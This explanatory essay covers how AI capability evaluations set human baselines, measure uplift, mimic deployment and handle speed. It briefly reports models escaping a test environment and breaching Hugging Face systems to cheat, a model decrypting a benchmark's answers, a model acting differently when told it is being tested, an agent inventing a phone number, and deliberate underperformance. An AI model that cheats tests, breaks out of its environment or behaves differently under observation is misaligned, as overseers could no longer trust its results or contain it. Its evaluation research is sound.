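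*STREAM* illustrates this with an invented model entry. Fifteen scientists with doctorates had eight hours, internet access without AI assistance, and basic modelling software. They earned $200 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores. They averaged 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 72%. If a model scored 68%, its score would fall within that interval, so even with this much care an evaluator could not safely conclude that it was better than experts of this kind.

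Poor elicitation of human participants makes the baseline too low, so the model may look more dangerous than it is, whereas poor elicitation of the model can hide its danger. Pay is one way to encourage participants' effort, but its effect can be small. In pilot studies for *ChatBench* (2025), incentives for correct answers raised accuracy on maths questions by about 3 percentage points.

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that people also tire, while an algorithm can repeat a task many times without getting worse. Evaluators sometimes give people a shorter test to cut costs, or mark them only on questions in their own field. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to disclose such differences. When a human baseline would be illegal or dangerous to collect, as with tasks that involve making prohibited substances, they would let the developer omit it if the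 developer explains why and offers another point of comparison, such as thresholds set by a panel of experts.

Published baselines often fall far short of this. Kang and colleagues examined 101 reports introducing benchmarks for questions about images. 52 had no human baseline, and about 28 more reported a human score but not the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit. For one benchmark that asks about small details in large images, the published human accuracy was 99%, but Kang and colleagues' own participants reached 61% at best. The comparison is rough because the questions and answer formats differed. Their participants also could not zoom in, so some details may have been too small for them to see, and a model that beat them would have done so partly by seeing finer detail.

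A baseline can also be too high. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Measuring real people under known conditions corrects this error too.

### RE-Bench and the effect of time

METR's RE-Bench is a set of seven open-ended problems in machine learning, such as making a program for graphics chips run faster. Each problem comes with working code to improve as far as possible. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that a score of 0 means no improvement on that code, and 1 means matching a baseline set by human experts. On a linear scale, if the original program took 100 seconds and the experts' version took 60, a version that took 70 would score 0.75.

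Whether AI systems or human experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) reports that the best AI systems of 2024 scored four times as high as human experts with a two-hour limit, but the experts scored twice as high with 32 hours. An evaluator could have given both sides equal time, published either result, and described the comparison as fair.

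Epoch AI reports that the highest AI score rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 at the end of 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro passed the expert baseline on average across the five problems it attempted. Because the baseline is fixed, this does not show whether experts with 32 hours would still lead. The problems are also unusually tidy, with quick feedback and little to do in parallel, whereas real AI research may involve millions of lines of code.

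Agents and humans given equal time may use it differently. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) could check their remaining time, tokens and computing budget at any time, but they finished with more than half of their token budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours early, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. A human researcher might have spent those hours improving the paper. On other tasks, agents used extra time well. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), where agents write tasks for other models, raising the limit from 45 to 180 minutes lifted one agent's score from 0.184 to 0.541. The agent needed the time to try its drafts on the target model and adjust their difficulty.

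*What will be the best normalized score achieved*, a forecasting question about RE-Bench, set explicit rules for a fair comparison between AI systems and people. An AI system could use any scaffold that gave it no systematic unfair advantage over the people in the baseline. It could not, for example, have internet access if they had none. It could submit several answers and keep the best, because people could also see their scores as they worked. Its computing could cost no more than the wages of a person doing the same task equally well. This maximum makes the comparison a test of whether the system can compete with a worker on price, whereas METR's protocol for autonomous abilities uses the cost of human labour to set a minimum budget.

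### Applying the argument to dangerous capabilities

None of these authors argues that dangerous capability tests should hold AI systems to human-like limits, so the case for doing so is an extrapolation from games and cognitive science. Firestone writes mainly about vision, Chollet about general intelligence, and Canaan and colleagues about games. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* lists Firestone's paper among recommendations that draw on cognitive science, including research on children and animals. McCaslin and colleagues write about dangerous capabilities, but they ask developers to disclose differences between the human and AI tests, not to slow the AI system. They also suggest that in many cases people in a human baseline should work under conditions like a potential attacker's.

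One obvious objection to comparing ability on equal terms is that harm does not depend on fair play. If an agent breaks into a network by trying thousands of inputs a minute, the owner suffers the same damage as if it had used one clever idea. Canaan and colleagues acknowledge that the speed and access that look unfair in a game may be extremely desirable in practical applications, and an attacker would value them for the same reason. Chollet, too, accepts that measuring skill alone is valid when the task itself is the goal. This applies when an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a hospital's computers.

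Supporters of matched tests can reply that such tests help to explain a success. An evaluator can run the same model *M* on the same task *T* twice, changing only one condition, such as speed. In the notation used earlier, the quantity of interest is

*f*(*M*, *T*, *C*_fast) − *f*(*M*, *T*, *C*_human).

A large difference means that the agent's success depends on speed, which defenders may be able to counter, for instance by locking an account after a few wrong passwords. If the difference is close to zero, the agent gets in with a few well-chosen actions, and such a lock would do little to stop it. The comparison helps in choosing safeguards, but it requires the unrestricted run as well as the limited one.

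Another part of the reply, that matched tests show whether an ability will transfer to other tasks, is weaker. Ordinary players beat OpenAI Five with unfamiliar strategies. Those defeats are a good reason to ask about transfer, but slowing the agent down beforehand might not have exposed the weakness. Millière and Rathkopf warn against what they call "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a method unlike a human's cannot be general. A machine that adds numbers by an unfamiliar algorithm can still add any numbers it is given. Similarly, an agent that finds flaws by testing thousands of inputs a minute may be able to find them in many different programs. To find out, an evaluator has to test it on unfamiliar programs at full speed.

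## The case for deployment conditions: measure what real users could do

A model that finds software flaws at full speed adds little danger if the people who would misuse it cannot afford to run it, cannot get past its safeguards, or already have a tool that works as well. Evaluators who want test conditions to match real use therefore ask what a particular group could achieve with the access, money, skill and time it has, and how much of that it could have achieved without the model.

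CSIS pictures this as a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is the actor's resources, such as expertise, equipment, materials and money, and a model can add some of the missing rungs. For instance, a model that can explain how to enrich uranium but cannot supply centrifuges might bring a well-equipped laboratory up to the gate and leave a novice far below it.

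Researchers call the difference a model makes to people's success "uplift". If a share *p*₁ of a group succeeds with the model and a share *p*₀ succeeds without it, the uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀, though some studies report a ratio instead. The result depends on what the comparison group may use. Most studies give that group the internet, but Reflection, the developer of a model called Beam, gave it another model. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether an early version of Beam helped a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, an existing model, did. A small difference in such a trial means that releasing Beam would add little to what novices can already get, even if both models are dangerous. But if each new developer compares its model only with the previous one, many small increases could add up to a large one.

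### The conditions a realistic test copies

AI products refuse some requests, screen others with classifiers (separate programs that look for dangerous content) and cap how much each customer may use. A realistic test leaves all these safeguards on and lets participants try to get around them. How much the safeguards hinder people seems to vary. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the people using AI in its trial met refusals, and that 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

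Price matters because an attack is worth more to some attackers than to others. A fraudster who hopes to take $50 from each victim will not spend $500 on tokens per victim, but a state agency might spend far more than that to hack one ministry. A realistic token budget therefore depends on how much the attacker expects to gain, as well as how much money they have.

Users also have to judge whether the model's advice is right. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people who worked with models and reported complete confidence in an answer scored only about 45% on average. Oracle feedback removes this difficulty, so a realistic test includes it only where real users would have it.

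Most cybersecurity exercises use vulnerable machines that nobody is watching, but the owner of a real network may notice an intruder and shut them out. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) want evaluators to add active defenders for this reason. They warn that such tests cost much more to build and that the results depend on how skilled the defenders are. An evaluator would have to decide whether to model the defenders on a large bank's security team or a small clinic's part-time technician.

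Finally, some harms require physical work. CSIS reports that researchers used AI in August 2026 to generate thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of them and got 16 working viruses. This took expert staff, specially trained models and extensive laboratory screening. A test of the model alone would measure none of these.

### Trials that compare people with and without a model

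The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, in which people are randomly assigned to work with or without a model. Apart from chance differences, the two groups should then differ only in their access to AI.

Zhang and colleagues' study was partly of this kind. It gave 57 people with little biology experience eight sets of questions and computer tasks relevant to biosecurity, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants alternated between using several models and using the internet alone, while the other 47 did their task under only one condition. Access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%.

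The models often did better without the novices. On one test of molecular biology, novices with models scored 25%, while models working alone scored 49%. A benchmark that runs the model alone would have overstated what these users could do. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. So an evaluator can't account for users' limitations by subtracting a fixed amount from a benchmark score.

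Laboratory work produced a much smaller effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. For eight weeks they worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

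Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. Models scored well on biology questions at the time, but those questions tested neither manual skill nor a novice's ability to spot a wrong answer. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because videos can show how to handle cells.

The models may still have helped despite this result. At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the people with models than of those without them had got that far. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial was also too small for such rare successes, with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

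Some readers took the result as proof that hands-on skill was the barrier. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) tested this explanation against the participants' chat records and laboratory notebooks. One task was to choose pieces of DNA from a collection and join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces with the right method, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%. Models had often given wrong advice at the earlier stage, which requires no laboratory skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

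Aguirre and colleagues ran a comparable trial in cybersecurity for UK AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of their 157 participants had access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and everyone attempted three complete attack sequences on practice systems. Almost nobody finished the harder two, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds, but most of the study's estimates were not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions of each sequence, where AI seems to have given them basic skills or the motivation to continue. A benchmark cannot detect this effect because it involves no beginners who might otherwise give up.

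Trials of this kind contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, according to Zhang and colleagues. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Anthropic's test of Opus 4, compared with 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.

However, a trial measures what typical participants achieve, and the dangerous person may be unusually persistent or unusually good at using models. If one novice in a thousand had such a talent, a group of 77 would have a 93% chance of including none of them. Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used the models more did better at growing cells, which is some evidence against a hidden group of exceptional users. But 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues accept that more proficient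 novices might have achieved more, and they caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Open-world evaluations

Evaluators can also make the setting realistic without including a human user. Kapoor and colleagues use the term "open-world evaluation" for tests that give an agent one or a few long, messy tasks, usually among live services and real customers. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and evaluators judge the run by reading its logs closely instead of averaging scores.

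Their App Store test shows what this adds. The agent needed about 45 minutes and $25 worth of tokens to build a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Nearly all the rest of the $1,000 cost came from checking for ten days whether Apple had approved it. People stepped in five times, but only the lost login details were the agent's fault. The other four interventions were due to Apple's rules, the evaluators' own safety check or a software crash. A benchmark would have had to remove those obstacles beforehand or count them as failures.

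The logs also included details that a pass-or-fail result would have hidden. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up. Partway through the wait, it reorganised its work unprompted and cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Apple approved the finished app even though its sound switch did nothing.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can err in the other direction too, because developers can train a model on any task they can specify precisely enough to grade automatically. Results from their own method are hard to compare, because a few runs are not enough to rank two models and the internet changes, so a test repeated a year later takes place under different conditions. The method also reproduces deployment only in part. The agent worked in a real environment, but Kapoor and colleagues allowed a generous budget and human help because they also wanted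 to see the agent at its best.

Tests of dangerous capabilities can't be fully realistic on any budget, because an evaluator cannot let an agent attack a working hospital. Even isolated tests have gone wrong. In July 2026, as CSIS recounts, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had broken out of their test environment. They compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, and took information that helped them cheat on the test. Evaluators therefore have to use copies of real-world settings, and a model may be able to tell that it is in a copy.

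### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. A copy of a booking website would be easy to recognise as a test if every price were a round number and the customers were called User 1 to User 20. Models can also pick up on subtler clues. When UK AISI put an agent in an isolated environment in April 2026 and tried to hide from it where it was, the agent still identified the institute by name and worked out who one of the human operators was.

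*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. The models were shown records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each was. A model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. However, these models were asked directly. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while working, or may not act differently if it does.

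At least one recent model acts differently when told it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Anthropic models in an environment that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

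A model's behaviour in a test may depend more on what it infers about the test's purpose than on whether it detects the test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models behaved less safely in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the true objective or a false one shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions.

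These experiments concern how models choose to behave. In a test of ability, a model's awareness that it is being tested can raise its score as well as lower it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs in which the model recognised that it was taking a web-search test, found the encrypted answers and decrypted them. A model might also lower its score by failing on purpose.

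Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they were evaluating it. They reasoned that an agent that gets an app into the App Store has shown it can do so, whatever it believed at the time. This is true of genuine successes, but failures become harder to interpret, because a model that suspects a test has one more possible reason to fail. They also told the agent that avoidable requests for help would count against it, and they suspect that this encouraged it to invent the phone number instead of asking.

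### Conditions that change after the test

Even a perfectly realistic test describes conditions that may change quickly. After the RAND cyber trial ended in January 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running models available in April. It solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person only had to deal with processes that got stuck. However, one model benefited from progress that another had already made on the same target.

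The human participants spent up to eight hours on these challenges with chatbots from 2025 and almost never finished the harder ones. Their results fairly reflected what people could do with a chatbot, but became a poor guide within months because newer models arrived and a scaffold could now carry out the steps that people had previously copied from a chat window. The price of an attempt had also fallen enough that almost any attacker could afford one.

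Access to a model can change even faster than its price. Refusals, rate limits and account bans work only while the developer controls the model, so a test that included them stops being realistic once the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them.

Trials are slow by comparison. A member of the laboratory trial's team, writing for METR (2026), reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that developers launched four new frontier models during it. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon of models on cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the time horizon grows almost sixfold in a year, and newer models have already exceeded the projection.

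The METR post proposes repeating the trials about every six months and using benchmarks for each model released in between. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial that already has participants is fairly cheap. The cyber time horizon can still grow about 2.4-fold in six months, but regular trials would at least show when benchmark results and human trial results start to diverge.

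Repeated tests need a task that stays the same. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tried this design by randomly assigning people to one of two models and giving everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Evaluators could repeat the test with each new model, although the task stops being informative once every group reaches the best possible result.

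Evaluators can also state the assumptions behind a result, so that readers can tell when it no longer applies. Hong and colleagues' result depends on models from mid-2025 and on novices with four hours of training in how to use them. It would still apply if the classifiers failed, because they were off during the trial. Deciding in advance what a future result would mean also helps. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

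Repeating a trial, like the retests that Redwood recommends, helps only if someone can still act on the new result. The METR post limits its proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, which excludes published weights, and to cases where the danger between trials is tolerable. Some threats are also hard to test at all. A trial of whether AI helps expert teams design new weapons would have to recruit scarce specialists and measure success on work that nobody has done. Theft is also a problem for stated assumptions, because a result that depends on the weights staying secret no longer holds once someone copies them, and the developer may not notice.

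## Whether speed counts as ability: evidence from real-time games

Several years before anyone tested language models for dangerous capabilities, developers of game-playing AI had to decide how fast their systems could act. In a real-time game, play continues while a player thinks, so a system can win by making better decisions or by making ordinary ones sooner. Much of the evidence on how speed limits affect test results comes from attempts to separate these two advantages.

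### AlphaStar and the limits of an average

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight, often with hundreds of units each. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar played five games against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. It won all ten, and DeepMind announced the result on 24 January 2019.

The conditions favored AlphaStar. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) reports that this version had looser limits on its rate of action than its successor. It played only one of the game's three races, on a single map, and TLO was not playing his usual race. AlphaStar also received data directly from the game instead of looking at a screen. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) compares its view to a camera zoomed out over the entire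 map, whereas a person sees one part in detail at a time. AlphaStar still could not see enemy units that the game normally hides.

Based on DeepMind's figures, speed did not appear to decide AlphaStar's matches. Packt Hub, a technology site, reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than its opponents, and took an average of 350 milliseconds to act on what it observed.

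Average actions per minute over a whole match do not show when the actions took place. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged about 180 actions per minute and MaNa about 270. In their busiest five seconds, AlphaStar reached a rate of 495 and MaNa 615. MaNa's peak came early in the game, when he was switching rapidly between his workers and his main building, to little effect. AlphaStar's came during the battle that probably won it the game, as it moved units out of danger and concentrated its fire on the weakest enemies. When professionals play each other, their five-second peaks in combat are mostly between 200 and 350. AlphaStar exceeded 500 in combat six times in its games against MaNa.

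The count also ignores precision. Suppose a person makes 300 actions in a minute, half of them repeats and misclicks, while a program makes 200 and never misses. The program has given 200 useful orders and the person only 150, despite the person's higher rate. Holding down a single key can add dozens of actions to a person's total.

On the day of the announcement, MaNa beat a new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera around the map as people do. He scouted carefully, built an army suited to beating AlphaStar's, and exploited its poor response to raids on its base. One game is weak evidence of how much the camera mattered, especially since this version had trained for only half as long as the ones that beat him.

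### The October 2019 limits

For the final version, Vinyals and colleagues set the conditions with professional players and the game's publisher, noting that there was no universally accepted notion of fairness in such matches. The agent could make at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that one such action could combine selecting units, choosing an ability and picking a target, which the game's own counter records as up to three actions. The cap therefore allowed up to 66 counted actions in five seconds, or 792 a minute, excluding repeats. Moving the camera also used up an action, although the game's counter ignores camera moves. A five-second cap limits bursts that an average over the whole match would miss, but an agent can still take its actions within one second and then wait.

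AlphaStar also had two sources of delay. Its actions took effect about 110 milliseconds after it observed the game. It also chose how long to wait between observations, which was 370 milliseconds on average and sometimes several seconds. If something unexpected happened just after an observation, AlphaStar would typically take about 480 milliseconds to respond.

The camera now hid some details of enemy units outside its view. AlphaStar kept a few advantages, such as selecting any of its units anywhere on the map, but it does not seem to have exploited them.

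Under these limits AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players. Depending on the race, it averaged 200 to 259 actions per minute, while its human opponents averaged 234 to 317. Its peak speeds were also lower than theirs. TLO, by then a member of the team, called the play "very fair", and MaNa could still spot weaknesses in it.

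Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents under different action caps, from no actions to no limit, in a simplified setup with one map and one race. Tighter caps made the agents much weaker. Surprisingly, looser caps also weakened them, possibly because the agents spent training perfecting control of individual units instead of learning varied strategies.

This result concerns training, so it does not show what would happen if someone removed the cap from a finished agent, which is closer to what an attacker would do with a language model. Vinyals and colleagues came nearer to that question in a separate test of a version of AlphaStar that had only learned to imitate human games. They played it against copies of itself under various caps and found that the standard cap did not weaken its play. An agent that has learned to play at a human pace may not benefit from extra speed until it has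 trained with it.

Speed without good decisions had not been enough either. Earlier StarCraft programs could take tens of thousands of actions per minute or view the whole map at once, but none had beaten a professional or even a strong casual player.

A cap on actions also probably doesn't isolate strategy. MaNa's early burst suggests that a professional's fingers can move much faster than they usually do in battle, where the player has to decide what each click should do. If deciding is what limits a player's speed, a system that gives more good orders per second is thinking faster, and many people would count that as part of being good at the game. But Vinyals and colleagues point out that StarCraft's designers built the game around human limits, so removing those limits changes which strategies work. A cap makes sense for measuring how well a system plays the game that people play.

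### Matching human reaction times

In Dota 2, reaction time matters more than the number of actions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five reacted to events in 217 milliseconds on average, with a range of 167 to 267. A typical human visual reaction takes about 250 milliseconds. OpenAI Five's delay was partly a by-product of the engineering, since the system acted only on every fourth frame of the game.

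OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, two games to none in April 2019. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, or 99% excluding the 3,140 games that the human players abandoned.

Even with a human-like delay, some of OpenAI Five's play looked superhuman. Canaan and colleagues cite the complaint that its characters interrupted spells and combined their powers in ways that seemed impossible for people. Part of the reason is that it saw every visible unit at once, whereas a person's reaction time of 250 milliseconds starts only when they are looking in the right place. Coordination was also easier because copies of one network controlled all five characters from nearly identical data, as Berner and colleagues describe.

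NCSOFT, a South Korean games company, gave its agents in the fighting game Blade & Soul an average delay of 230 milliseconds to match the game's professional players (Oh, Rho and colleagues, 2019, *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The agents and their human opponents used the same type of character with the same skills. The agents won 21 of 34 games (62%) against five professionals, but the result depended heavily on fighting style. The aggressive agent won 11 of 12, the balanced one 5 of 12 and the defensive one 5 of 10. At the live event, the three agents won three of seven games.

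The professionals' comments help explain the aggressive agent's record. Human players often need a short break between exchanges, and this agent never gave them one. The delay had equalised reaction times, but the agent could still keep going without rest.

In *Quake III Arena*, DeepMind's agents took an average of 258 milliseconds from first seeing an opponent to trying to tag them, compared with 559 for people. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) reports that the agents won just as often when their successful tags took up to 375 milliseconds on average, but that their win rate fell to 85% at 448. This suggests that they did not depend on their very fastest reactions. However, people needed 627 milliseconds for a successful tag, so the comparison did not extend to human speed.

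Adding delay also changes the skill a game requires. In *FootsiesGym* (2026), a simple fighting game for AI research, agents with no delay simply reacted to whatever the opponent did. With more delay, they could no longer react to some attacks and had to predict them. With too much, their play became almost random. A test designer who adds 200 milliseconds for fairness may therefore replace a test of reflexes with a test of prediction.

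### Language models and a running clock

Game-playing systems of 2019 were so fast that developers slowed them down for fairness. Language models have been too slow, because they may write hundreds of words of reasoning before each move. Most benchmarks don't measure this delay. *System1-Arena* (2026) notes that tests of web agents, coding and customer support usually pause the environment while the model decides.

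Models can score much lower when a game doesn't pause while they choose each move. In *Orak* (2025), three models that took 20 to 99 seconds per step all scored zero at StarCraft's hard level once the game ran in real time. At the easy level, all three had perfect scores with pauses, but only GPT-4o kept its perfect score without them.

Newer models are quicker but still have difficulty with tasks in which delay matters. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 50 such tasks, including winning an online auction, booking cinema seats before they sell out, and steering a snake in a game. When the clock ran in real time, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 44% of tasks in its best run and succeeded all three times on only 36%.

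Tang and colleagues then compared three clocks on six of the models. The first ran in real time and the second stopped while the model was generating its answer. The third converted the model's output into simulated time at 64 tokens per second, so that a model writing *n* tokens before its move acted after a delay of

Δ*t* = *n* / 64 seconds.

This third clock converts tokens to time at a fixed rate, so longer reasoning takes more time but the speed of a company's servers has no effect. In one game with a ten-second limit per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash used 1,501 tokens and 12.5 real seconds on its first decision and ran out of time. At the fixed rate, the same answer would have counted as more than 23 seconds.

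The table compares these results with those of *S1Arena-MM* (2026), which tested "decision models". These models pick from a list of options instead of writing out an answer.

| Model | Time per decision (seconds) | Score when paused | Score in real time | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, high reasoning effort | 5.2 | 70% of tasks | 14% | Tang and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | 3.4 | 70% of tasks | 24% | Tang and colleagues |
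| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 5.7 | 58% of tasks | 8% | Tang and colleagues |
| OneJev-27B | 1.1 | 39.8 points of progress | 38.2 | *S1Arena-MM* |
| d3 | 0.8 | 40.9 points of progress | 34.2 | *S1Arena-MM* |
| OneJev-9B | 0.5 | 32.2 points of progress | 35.7 | *S1Arena-MM* |

The two tests use different tasks and scores, so results can only be compared within each row. Pausing the game greatly changed the scores of models that took several seconds to respond. For the decision models, which took about a second or less, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

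Server speed was only part of the problem. On the token clock, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash still completed 30% and 34% of tasks, less than half their scores with the clock paused. More reasoning helped all six models when the clock was paused, but in real time it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 16% to 8%.

Models can also rank differently depending on whether the game pauses while they respond. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a decision model that took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six games when they paused. In real time, it averaged 1.51 on a 100-point scale of progress, while Jev averaged 13.51. VideoGameBench, an older benchmark, also has live and paused modes, so evaluators could already check for such reversals.

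Fast answers alone did not produce good play, just as they had not for the early StarCraft programs. No model in Pan and colleagues' test averaged more than 16.62 in real time. Tang and colleagues used an AI judge to sort 2,326 failures from their real-time runs, and it attributed 41% to timing mistakes. These included thinking for too long, but also overlooking a change on the screen and acting when the model should have waited.

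People did better than the models on the games but worse on the web tasks. Tang and colleagues recruited 27 people, who completed 72% of the games, compared with 31.7% for the best model. On the web tasks, people managed 7.3% and GPT-6 Astra 52.2%. People acted about every 0.9 seconds and the models only every 3 to 11 seconds, so the models probably did better on the web tasks because they absorbed long instructions and unfamiliar rules more quickly. Slowing the models to a human pace would make no sense here, since they are already slower.

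### A slow model can direct a fast one

A model that scores low in real time could still be dangerous in fast-moving situations, because its users can have the slow, careful thinking done in advance. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, try out corrections while the game was paused, and write instructions for Jev to follow. After two rounds, Jev's average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19 without any help during play. This cost about $24. The same instructions raised another small model's average from 12.22 to 25.05, but made a third model worse at two of the six games.

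Evaluators who want to know what the strongest user could achieve should therefore test such combinations before they treat a slow model as harmless. They also need to check which part supplies the skill. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) reports that in a shooting game, gpt-6-sol took more than five seconds per decision and killed an average of 0.43 enemies per game. A much smaller model hit with every shot when it only had to pick a target about once a second, but that accuracy came from the hand-written rules that did the aiming and firing.

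Specialised systems can also make a general model's slowness irrelevant. In *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (2026), a tiny model that needed 29 milliseconds per decision got more kills than much larger language models, even when every model had over half a second between decisions.

Latency also depends on hardware and network connections, which can improve without any change to the model. To account for this, *OmniGameArena* (2026) pauses the game during each call and then advances it by the time the model itself took. It excludes models whose measured times include queues or network delays. When thinking time was counted this way, players made about 18 moves per game instead of 42. This method is fairer to the models, but a user who faces a real queue will get worse results than the test shows.

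### When speed is part of the threat

Capping a system's speed helps evaluators judge whether it makes better decisions than a person. In security, however, the harm can depend on whether the attacker finishes before someone intervenes. In those cases, slowing the system down removes part of what the evaluator wanted to measure.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a hacking campaign in which a group it identified as Chinese state-sponsored used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. At its peak the system made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could have matched. It also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic did not measure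 how many of the break-ins depended on speed. But a test limited to human pace could at best have shown whether the model could carry out each step, not how many organisations a few people could use it to attack at once.

Simple arithmetic shows why a model that is hopeless at video games may be fast enough here. Suppose that an attack in an isolated practice environment takes *N* steps, each step takes *L* seconds, and the defenders shut the attacker out *R* seconds after the first step. The attack finishes in time if

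*N* × *L* < *R*.

With 40 steps and defenders who need ten minutes, *L* must be below 15 seconds. A person who takes a minute per step would need 40 minutes and fail. A model that takes five seconds per step would finish in 200 seconds. Claude Opus 5 took about five seconds per decision when it completed only 14% of Tang and colleagues' tasks. If an evaluator limited the five-second model to one step a minute to make the comparison with people fair, it would fail too, and the result would badly understate the danger.

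Speed does not always help the attacker. Automatic defences can respond in a fraction of a second, and a burst of activity may trigger them, so a careful attacker might go slowly. If someone is studying a copy of a program on their own computer, no defender is trying to stop them, and an evaluator loses little by pausing the clock. Speed can also matter when nobody intends an attack. Pan and colleagues warn that a fast agent following bad instructions may repeat a harmful action many times before a person can step in.

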